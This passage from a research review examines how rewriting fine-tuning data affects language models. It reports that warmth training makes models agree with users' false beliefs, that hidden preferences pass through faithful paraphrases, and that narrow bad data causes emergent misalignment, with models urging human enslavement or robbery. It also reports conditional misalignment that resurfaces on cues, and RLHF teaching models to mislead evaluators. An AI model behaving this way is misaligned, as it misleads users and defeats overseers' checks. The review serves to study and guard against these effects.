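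The GPT-4o comparison is also less well controlled than the other two. The researchers trained the cold version at a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the model at each step) because training was unstable at the higher one. For the two open models, they used the same settings for warm and cold training.

The researchers also gave the original models a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling them to be warm. In the preprint's results, this alone lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 on questions with a false belief. Bad training data can't explain this loss, because no rewritten answers were involved. However, the effect was inconsistent, since the same prompt raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4 points.

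Shorter replies and changes in refusals explain little of the result. Warm replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjustment for length. Refusals are harder to rule out because the accuracy figures mostly exclude them. According to the preprint, Llama-70B gave 633 refusals on medical questions before warmth training and only 50 afterwards. If the original model had declined the hardest questions, the warm one may look worse partly because it attempted them. But Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B refused more medical questions after training, and they lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

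Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and inaccuracy was already in the models. People often soften the truth to be kind, and language models learn from what people write. Human raters may also have rewarded earlier versions of the models for being pleasant rather than correct. Training on warm answers would then strengthen the whole pattern, including the habit of agreeing, even if every training answer was true. The study doesn't test this directly.

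The researchers are cautious about applying the result to commercial chatbots, because companies may use more sophisticated training and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. But a companionship app might train on much more emotional conversations than these and do more harm. The researchers also note that the warm and cold answers may differ in ways other than warmth.

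### Warmth and formal politeness

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a warm tone, which differs from the courteous, professional tone that the shop in the first section wanted. They defined warmth by features such as empathy, validating language, the inclusive "we" and an informal style, and their prompt called for the voice of a person's "closest and most supportive friend". A phrase like "Dear customer, thank you for your question" is polite but does not fit that description.

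Formal politeness resembles the cold answers in avoiding intimacy and not commenting on the user's feelings, but it resembles the warm ones in avoiding blunt contradiction. A model trained to be endlessly courteous might therefore learn to avoid saying "no". The study gives no direct evidence either way. Its automatic warmth score wouldn't settle this, because it rates text by how likely it is to follow "My friend said" compared with "The stranger said", and formal text tends to get a low score.

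A developer therefore can't assume that a polite rewrite will lower accuracy by 7 points, or that it won't lower accuracy at all. The result applies much more directly to prompts that ask for an "empathetic" or "caring" tone, which are common in customer support and healthcare.

### Can better data prevent the harm?

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that the harm from training a model to be warm comes from the examples used to teach warmth. They studied safety rather than accuracy, mainly by measuring how often a model complied with harmful requests, such as a request for torture methods.

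Cheung and Yang repeated Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-4o to rewrite ShareGPT answers in a warmer tone, and trained four small models on the result. Two of the four then complied with harmful requests more often than before. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change, but they trained their open models with a learning rate of 0.00001. Cheung and Yang's rate was twenty times as high, and this heavier training may have done more damage.

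Cheung and Yang then changed both halves of each pair. GPT-4o rewrote the user's message to sound sceptical, blunt and hard to please, and rewrote the answer to be warm and calming without giving in. This was meant to teach the model to be warm while holding its position. When they rewrote only the user's half, the models became safer but mostly lost the warmth that the training was meant to produce. When they rewrote both halves, all four models were warmer than before training and complied with fewer harmful requests.

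The advantage over ordinary warm rewriting was less certain. The researchers compared the two methods on four models with two safety tests, and only three of the eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither difference for Qwen was significant. In a further experiment with mental-health conversations, five of the eight differences were significant.

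The scoring may also favour the method being tested. A program counted a reply as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". A model that has learned to calm people down may apologise more often, even when it goes on to help with the request.

The study does not show that the same design would prevent the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Scores on MMLU fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points after training on the new pairs. The method also requires rewriting the customer's question, so the answer has to fit a message that no customer sent. Cheung and Yang read 100 of the rewritten examples and judged that 95 had kept their content. That rate may be acceptable in a study of tone, but in a set of 50,000 support answers it would leave about 2,500 with changed content.

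### Preferences hidden in faithful paraphrases

In the warmth study, a reader could see that the answers had become warmer. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait, so a reader has no such clue.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way, through numbers written by a model that had learned to behave badly.

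Few developers train on lists of numbers, but Gisler and colleagues also found the effect in paraphrasing, which is very close to polishing. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates, always with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. One version of the model had a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, and the other had no system prompt.

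A model judge then scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded anything at or below 0.95. They also removed paraphrases with words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of those the first had accepted. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked the trained models about their favourite animals.

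The model chose dolphins 19.1 points more often when trained on paraphrases from the dolphin-loving version than when trained on paraphrases from the neutral version. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. Even after training on faithful paraphrases of negative claims, such as "dolphins are vicious bullies", the model chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

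People checked whether the paraphrases were faithful only for some that the judges had flagged, so small differences in meaning may remain. The researchers also looked for words that the dolphin-loving version used more often. One of the few candidates was "wave", which appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, always in a sensible context. Someone reading the pairs one at a time would have had no reason to object to any of them.

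*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect with a different model and with data even closer to this report's subject. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference for tigers paraphrased the Alpaca dataset, and another copy of the same model trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference.

### Which pairs of models are at risk

The effect is strongest when the model that writes the data and the model that trains on it start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory. A preference corresponds to a particular change in a model's parameters, and that change also slightly alters which words or numbers the model produces. When an identical model learns to produce the same output, its parameters tend to move in a similar direction, so it picks up the preference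 too. In a model with different parameters, learning the same output need not produce the preference.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) gives an example with a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. Training a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on those answers raised its letter-counting score by 16.8 points. A Nemotron model trained on answers from a letter-counting model of another family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

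A preference can also pass between models with different base models, however. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama model did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition more systematically with small models that differed in known ways. They counted the training runs in which a model's preference for the target animal rose above that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs when both models were the same, with a median increase of 35.3 points in those runs. It happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points, when the models came from the same family but had different starting parameters and saw their original training data in a different order.

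Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the text in that work still contained some associations with the trait, despite filtering. A careful reader might have noticed them.

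Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust enough to matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

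The claim about LoRA now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all 160 million parameters of a model. That model is tiny by current standards, so the effect may still be weaker in full training of large models. Many developers use LoRA anyway, because it needs less computing power.

The risk of passing on a hidden trait seems small when a developer rewrites answers with a commercial chatbot and trains an open model from another company. The risk is greater when a model rewrites its own training answers, as in the self-distillation experiments in the previous section, so a developer may have to weigh it against the benefits of that method.

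Sharing a base model is harmless if the rewriter has no trait that the trained model lacks. The neutral version of GPT-4.1 nano did not make its copies fonder of dolphins or eagles when it paraphrased the sentences attacking those animals. The danger comes from a rewriter with extra training or an unusual system prompt. A prompt such as "You are a passionate fan of our brand" resembles the ones in these experiments and might affect even answers that don't mention the brand. This is a guess, because most of the experiments used favourite animals.

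### Testing the trained model as well as the pairs

A faithfulness check can catch errors within a single pair, including an unjustified "you're right". But it won't show how a model will behave after training on thousands of reassuring answers, and reading more pairs won't help if each one is acceptable. With hidden preferences, the neutral paraphrase and the biased one can both be faithful, so even a perfect check would pass them.

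The developer therefore has to test the trained model too. A useful test compares two models trained with the same settings, one on the source answers and one on the rewritten answers. Comparing the second model only with the untrained one would not separate the effects of rewriting from those of fine-tuning in general.

The questions need definite answers and should resemble what real users write. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest losses when questions included additions that the shop could easily copy. The shop could ask "How long do I have to return shoes?" and then repeat the question, adding "I've had an awful week, and I'm sure it's 60 days." A model that gives the right deadline only the first time has learned to agree with customers.

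A handful of questions won't be enough to compare two models. If one model gets 20% of 500 questions wrong and the other 27%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 6 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Asking both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

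The system prompt also matters, because Nief and colleagues' wolf result means that a test without the training prompt could miss most of an effect that customers would see. It makes sense to test with the finished product's prompt, and also with the training prompt if that is different.

Hidden traits are harder to test for because a test finds only the preferences that somebody thinks to ask about. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. For rewritten answers, the record should include the rewriter's full prompt and any extra training it had, since the answers may contain no sign of either.

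## Training experiments that vary the share of wrong answers

The value of checking depends on how much harm unchecked errors do. If a set with 5% wrong answers trains a model almost as well as a clean one, a developer can miss a few errors without doing much harm. Researchers have tested this by training models on known shares of wrong answers. The effects range from almost none to making a chatbot praise Nazi ideology.

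### Wrong answers that did little harm

The most reassuring results come from models that learn to reason from training answers with a long chain of thought, in which the writer tries an approach, checks it and often backtracks before giving a final answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 such answers to maths problems. In one set every final answer was right, and in another every one was wrong. They also damaged the right answers in various ways. These are average scores on four maths tests:

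| Training answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% |
| Right final answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Right, with half the digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Right, with 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Right, with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Right, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Right, with all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |

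Training only on wrong answers still produced two-thirds of the gain. The gap was wider on AIME 2024, a hard math competition (30% against 40%), but the test has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of three.

The training answers in the last row kept a correct solution with a step-by-step explanation and lost only the exploratory reasoning before it, yet the model did worse than with no training. A chatbot that turns a messy chain of thought into a clean solution could harm the model in a similar way without introducing any errors.

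Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. A small Qwen model attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, and a program sorted the attempts into 22,222 with the right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. On maths tests, models trained only on the wrong attempts were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the right ones. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two groups' averages differed by about a point.

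Adding wrong answers to the training set helped when right ones were scarce. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 right answers averaged 20.4% on the maths tests. Adding five wrong answers for each right one raised this to 26.4%, although it also made the training set six times as large. The benefit shrank as the number of right answers grew.

The models don't seem to have memorised the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues tested them on the problems used in training, and Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose by 21.5 points to 34.6% after training on wrong answers, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on right ones. The researchers conclude that such training mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work; a long solution with one mistake is still mostly good practice for that.

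The difficulty of the problems may also help explain the small gap. A problem that the Qwen model failed 15 times out of 16 supplied 15 wrong attempts and only one right one, so the wrong set must have contained more hard problems. If models learn more from hard problems, this would have offset some of the harm from the errors.

### Filters that removed useful answers

If wrong answers do little harm, removing them should bring little benefit. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found this to be so, in a project of more than 1,000 experiments on building training data for reasoning. The team had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that passed.

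In maths, training on a random choice of 31,600 answers led to a score of 64.8%, compared with 61.4% when a GPT model verified the answers first. Training on all 63,200 answers led to a score of 65.6%, within the margin of error of the random choice. Other filters scored highest in coding and science, but none did clearly better than keeping every answer. The researchers left answer filtering out of their final recipe, which produced 1.2 million examples.

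Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, help explain why a filter can fail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with machine-written solutions, keeping only solutions that passed machine-written tests. Requiring two passed tests instead of one raised the model's score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it because the stricter rule removed mainly the harder problems. In a separate comparison, a model trained on mostly hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on mostly easy problems.

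Accepting solutions that passed only 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the quality of the tests. With the simplest tests, a looser threshold lowered the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point, because these tests already let through many bad solutions.

The tests were often at fault. Programmers reviewed the tests for 300 problems and judged only 21% to be both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the machine-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The machine-written tests agreed with the expert tests barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.07), while the kappa between junior and senior experts was 0.77.

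Gureja and colleagues then isolated the effect of correctness by comparing two sets of solutions to the same problems. One set passed 85% of its tests on average and the other 5%. The model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher. This comparison removes the advantage that wrong answers may have gained from harder problems in the maths studies, and it shows that training on less correct solutions modestly reduced performance. The researchers argue that developers should adjust their filters rather than abandon them, because without any filter a large number of poor solutions would enter the training set.

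Rejecting a generated solution can remove a hard problem from the training set. A developer who rewrites existing answers can restore the source answer when a rewrite fails the filter, so a strict filter does less harm, provided the source answers are sound.

### Bad advice that changed behaviour everywhere

Experiments with deliberately bad answers provide evidence on the other side. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including assertions that AI should enslave humans and violent or illegal advice.

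The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a selected set of questions, compared with none before training. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect on the standard questions when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

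*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to ordinary advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

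Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. They also contained more technical detail and were harder to notice, so a quick read is less likely to catch them.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity inside the model, that is most active on text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the harm in the fine-tuned versions. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models.

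Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that harmful replies tended to be more common the more closely a prompt resembled the training data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harm). Both accounts could be partly right. Either way, a developer should test the trained model on questions close to its training data.

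### The share of bad answers at which the change appears

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, keeping each training set at 6,000 pairs. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in coding the share had to reach 75%. The internal feature linked to toxic characters was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the standard questions still showed no harm.

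Those thresholds apply only to general questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and then asked the same questions in two ways. One version was plain. The other came with a system prompt telling the model to format its reply as a Python string, which made it resemble the coding data. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. These are the results for GPT-4o:

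| Bad answers | Share of training set | Misaligned replies to plain questions | Misaligned replies to questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Poisonous fish recipes | 20% | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

Some misalignment appeared with the coding format even when only 5% of the training set was insecure code. A developer who tested such a model only with general questions would have found nothing wrong.

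Adding good answers afterwards can hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that training on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misaligned replies from a model previously trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat, but the misalignment still returned when the prompt contained cues from the coding data.

Small rates of misalignment are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, with no malicious content. Some malicious datasets have produced similar rates. The main results above are better supported because the researchers trained comparison models on good answers or asked matched questions without the cue.

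Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured accuracy and misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 pairs about coding, finance, health and law, of which between 10% and 90% were wrong. The paper contradicts itself on the range that matters most to a developer, 10% to 25% wrong answers. According to the abstract, wrong answers in this range dramatically lower performance, but according to the results section, the effect is insignificant.

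The paper's results also consistently show that models recovered reliably only when at least half of the training answers were correct, and that the original GPT-4o did better than nearly all the fine-tuned versions. The test had only 100 machine-written questions per field, and a model judged the answers, so it would be unwise to use this study to set a safe error rate.

### Why the results differ

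The maths studies counted correct answers, while the misalignment studies mostly counted harmful ones. Training on flawed solutions could improve a model's reasoning and also make it more willing to give bad advice, but neither maths study reports a test for this.

The source of the errors may explain the difference. In the maths studies, a model tried to solve the problem and failed, so its mistakes probably pointed in many directions. In the misalignment studies, a model wrote bad answers on purpose, and every answer pushed the trained model the same way. The size of the training set can't explain the difference, because Li, Cao and colleagues used about 4,600 pairs and Betley and colleagues used 6,000. The subject can't explain it either, because maths was one of the eight fields in which Wang and colleagues found misalignment.

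The loss formula from the first section shows why wrong answers do more harm when they repeat the same mistake. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training answers. Suppose 100 answers state a shop's return deadline, and 80 correctly say 30 days while 20 give a wrong number. If the 20 wrong numbers are all different, each gets a probability of about 1%, and "30" remains the most likely at 80%. If all 20 say 14 days, the model gives "14" about a fifth of the time. If more than half of the answers share a mistake, it becomes the model's usual answer.

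A model's factual knowledge is also more vulnerable to wrong answers than its reasoning. Every worked solution gives the model practice in breaking down a problem, so thousands of others can outweigh a bad one. But the fitting instructions for a particular boiler may appear in only one pair, and if they are wrong, no other pair can correct them. The model may not learn a fact it sees only once, because models learned unfamiliar facts slowly in the experiments described earlier. If it does learn the wrong instructions, though, it will repeat them to every customer who asks.

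The effect of wrong answers also depends on how strong the starting model is. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved only 16.7% of the AIME problems before training, so it had much to gain from long worked solutions, even flawed ones. GPT-4o already scored between 96% and 100% in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, so wrong answers could do little except harm. Emergent misalignment was also strongest in the most capable models that Betley and colleagues tested. The maths results are therefore little reassurance for a developer who fine-tunes a strong current model.

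### The errors of a single prompt

Rewriting errors fall between these two kinds. They aren't meant to cause harm, but they often skew in one direction, like the lost hedges and added reassurance in the earlier experiments.

The error rate of the whole set is a poor guide to the damage when the errors are concentrated in one topic. Suppose a shop has 50,000 pairs, of which 500 concern faulty goods, and the rewriter drops the exception for faulty goods from 400 of them. Only 0.8% of the set is wrong, which a maths study would suggest ignoring, but the trained model will usually turn away customers with faulty goods because 80% of the answers about them are wrong.

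The fish-recipe experiment comes closest to this case. A fifth of the training answers were bad, and they made up all the answers on one topic. The harm appeared in responses to questions about fishing and the sea. The experiment measured misaligned behaviour, not mistakes about a policy, so it is only an analogy. It still supports checking each important topic separately and prioritising topics where the prompt is likely to cause problems.

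Broad misalignment seems a much smaller risk for the shop. A missing exception doesn't look malicious, and the control experiments suggest that apparent malice is part of the cause. However, a retest by Dubiński and colleagues weakens this reasoning. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching showed significant misalignment when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

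Health and safety answers deserve more caution. An answer that loses the warning "do not mix this with bleach" in rewriting closely resembles the subtly wrong advice that caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the training data. No experiment described here used accidental rewriting errors, so it is unknown whether a training set full of them would have the same effect.

### Human-written answers and repeated rounds

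A developer might add human-written answers to dilute a rewriter's mistakes. In some fields, though, an answer isn't better for training just because a person wrote it. When Gureja and colleagues trained models on human-written and machine-written solutions to the same programming problems, the average scores were within a point of each other. Human-written data matters more when developers train several generations of models, each partly on the output of the last, because it helps guard against model collapse.

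*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed findings, from theory and earlier experiments, on how much human data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that errors stay within a limit if the original human data remains in the training set as machine-made data accumulates. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that some collapse can persist unless the machine-made share shrinks towards zero. Both findings can hold, because a model can stop getting worse without recovering what it has lost.

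Luo and colleagues wanted each generation to be better than the last. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and GPT-5 mini verified the answers and put them into a standard form. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 500 of these pairs, the human-written set and everything from earlier rounds. GPT-5 mini's job was close to a rewriter's, except that it also checked whether the answers were correct.

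After five rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had these average scores on four tests of maths, science and general reasoning:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% |
| Human-written pairs only | 44.6% |
| Plus questions from the *Self-Instruct* method | 43.9% |
| Plus questions from the new method | 45.2% |

The new method generates questions about the model's weak skills, then keeps those that the model answers in several different but plausible ways. In a longer run with a smaller Llama model, scores rose for nine rounds, by less each time.

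The *Self-Instruct* row shows the risk of relying on verification alone. Those 2,500 extra pairs had passed the same GPT-5 mini check, yet the model did slightly worse than with human-written pairs only, as did all four of the other models in the study. An average can also hide a loss. After training on accumulated machine-made data, one model improved at skills it already had but got worse at algebra and scheduling problems.

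Every method used the GPT-5 mini check, so the study can't show how much the check contributed. Luo and colleagues cite a paper by Feng and colleagues, *Beyond Model Collapse*, as showing that selection by a verifier can prevent collapse. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how good the verifier would have to be. Let e be the share of wrong answers before filtering, s the filter's sensitivity (the share of errors it catches), and f the share of good answers it rejects by mistake. The share of wrong answers that remains is

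$$e' = \frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

If 10% of the answers are wrong and a filter removes half of them along with a tenth of the correct ones, 5.8% of the remaining answers are wrong. A filter that removes correct and wrong answers at the same rate shrinks the set without changing the share of wrong answers.

Over several rounds, the filter has to remove errors faster than training adds them. If each new generation doubles the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, wrong answers must pass the filter at less than half the rate of right ones for the ratio to fall. The filter in the example passes 50% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so the ratio would still grow by about 11% a round. If it caught 60% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, the ratio would shrink by about 11% a round.

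This calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, which is unlikely when one prompt has produced them. A filter that checks rewritten answers without the source answer may miss every case where the rewrite dropped an exception. If 5% of the answers have that fault, and the filter misses them all while rejecting a tenth of the good answers, the faulty share of the remaining answers rises to 5.5%.

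## Tests of the checkers: people, model judges and simple programs

In the arithmetic above, the data improved from round to round when the filter caught 60% of the errors, but not when it caught 50%. Few developers know which figure is closer to their own checkers' rate. The best way to find out is to insert errors into some sound texts, mix these with untouched ones, and count how many of the errors a checker reports and how many of the untouched texts it rejects.

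*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts that had been deliberately altered. The researchers changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5, turned "performs comparably" into a claim of superiority, and reversed stated conclusions. Similar changes could be made to rewritten answers to test whether checkers catch them.

### People reading confident prose

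Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions in different tones. Crowd workers marked the answers for specific errors, and the researchers carefully marked a smaller sample themselves as a standard of comparison. These are the shares of answers in which each group found an error:

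| Tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Changed information from the request, crowd | Changed information from the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Even if every error the crowd reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers and fewer than a tenth in assertive ones. They may have caught more than half in cautious answers. These ratios are rough because the two groups marked different numbers of answers. Chatbots also made more mistakes in 2023 than they do now, but human readers have not changed much since then.

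When a rewriter removes hedges, it removes a cue that makes readers suspicious. Readers are more likely to double-check "Usually no after 30 days" than "Unfortunately, we are unable to accept returns."

Agreement between readers does not show that they are right, since readers who all miss the same error agree perfectly. On Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd workers scored 0.94 for spotting refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which the researchers considered good. The workers also let their judgment on one criterion affect their judgment on another. When Hosking and colleagues substituted answers to a different question, workers correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although an irrelevant answer can still be true.

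Later work supports this. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of training a model to win human approval, as developers do with most commercial chatbots. The training made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. People's error rate in judging its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and in judging its answers to questions from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

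### Time, practice and expertise

None of these studies deliberately varied the reading time, so the evidence on haste is indirect. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking two answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. The median worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error, including web searches.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers use the web to check 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. In the first wave, individual workers gave the right verdict 75.1% of the time, checking about 25 sentences an hour. In a later wave, workers from the same pool reached 82.7%, but averaged only 13 sentences an hour. The researchers attribute the gain to practice, though the extra time may have helped as much.

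Checkers need expertise more for judging correctness than for judging faithfulness. *ReFACT* (2025), a test built by altering scientific answers from Reddit, gives as an example a passage on DNA replication that describes RNA mechanisms. The passage reads well and uses the right kind of terms, so a reader who doesn't know biology would probably accept it.

### Help from a machine

Jain and colleagues also built a model that searches the web and judges each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, more often than individual workers or the majority vote of several workers (80.6%). The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave an overall accuracy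 of 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues' result is more encouraging than that of *JHealthBench-L*, where a model's estimate of which cases needed work was too unreliable to use. This may be because they measured how consistently the model answered and used labelled sentences to choose the cut-off.

Showing people the model's work helped only when they saw its search results and quoted evidence without its reasoning and verdict. These workers were more accurate than unaided workers when the model was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers when the model was right but worse when it was wrong. Combining the model with a majority vote of people who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. In the later wave, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the model's confidence,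 reduced accuracy.

On questions of interpretation, people may adopt a model's suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label quotes from community discussions by theme. Without help, a majority of five workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The workers who saw the labels were no faster, though they had an extra question to answer, and most felt more confident. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a developer who measured agreement would have thought the labels had become more reliable.

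### Checkers who use chatbots

People hired to check a chatbot's output may use a chatbot to do it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a chatbot for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated the share at about 30% on another platform, Prolific. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making the text harder to copy reduced the share from 27.6% to about 16%. Of 31 workers who had left clear traces of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

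Crowd workers still use chatbots to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed chatbot answers in their data. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used chatbots for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers admitted using a chatbot to fill in the survey.

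All these figures come from writing tasks. A worker who only has to tick "same meaning" has less reason to cheat, but cheating is also harder to detect in that kind of task. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that detectors of machine-written text are no use on multiple-choice answers. They instead measure agreement between workers beyond what a chatbot's own answers would explain.

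Workers who secretly use a chatbot to check rewrites may still check them well. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that seemed machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than the others. But the developer no longer knows whether a person or a model is doing the checking. If a worker pastes the original and the rewrite into the chatbot that did the rewriting, the same model writes and checks the text while the developer pays for a human check.

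### Model judges and their preferences

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) summarises earlier findings that model judges may change their choice when the order of two answers changes, and that they tend to favour long answers and answers they generated themselves. The preference for long answers is a particular problem here because rewriting often makes answers longer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research that found judges can also favour models from their own family or models that behave like them.

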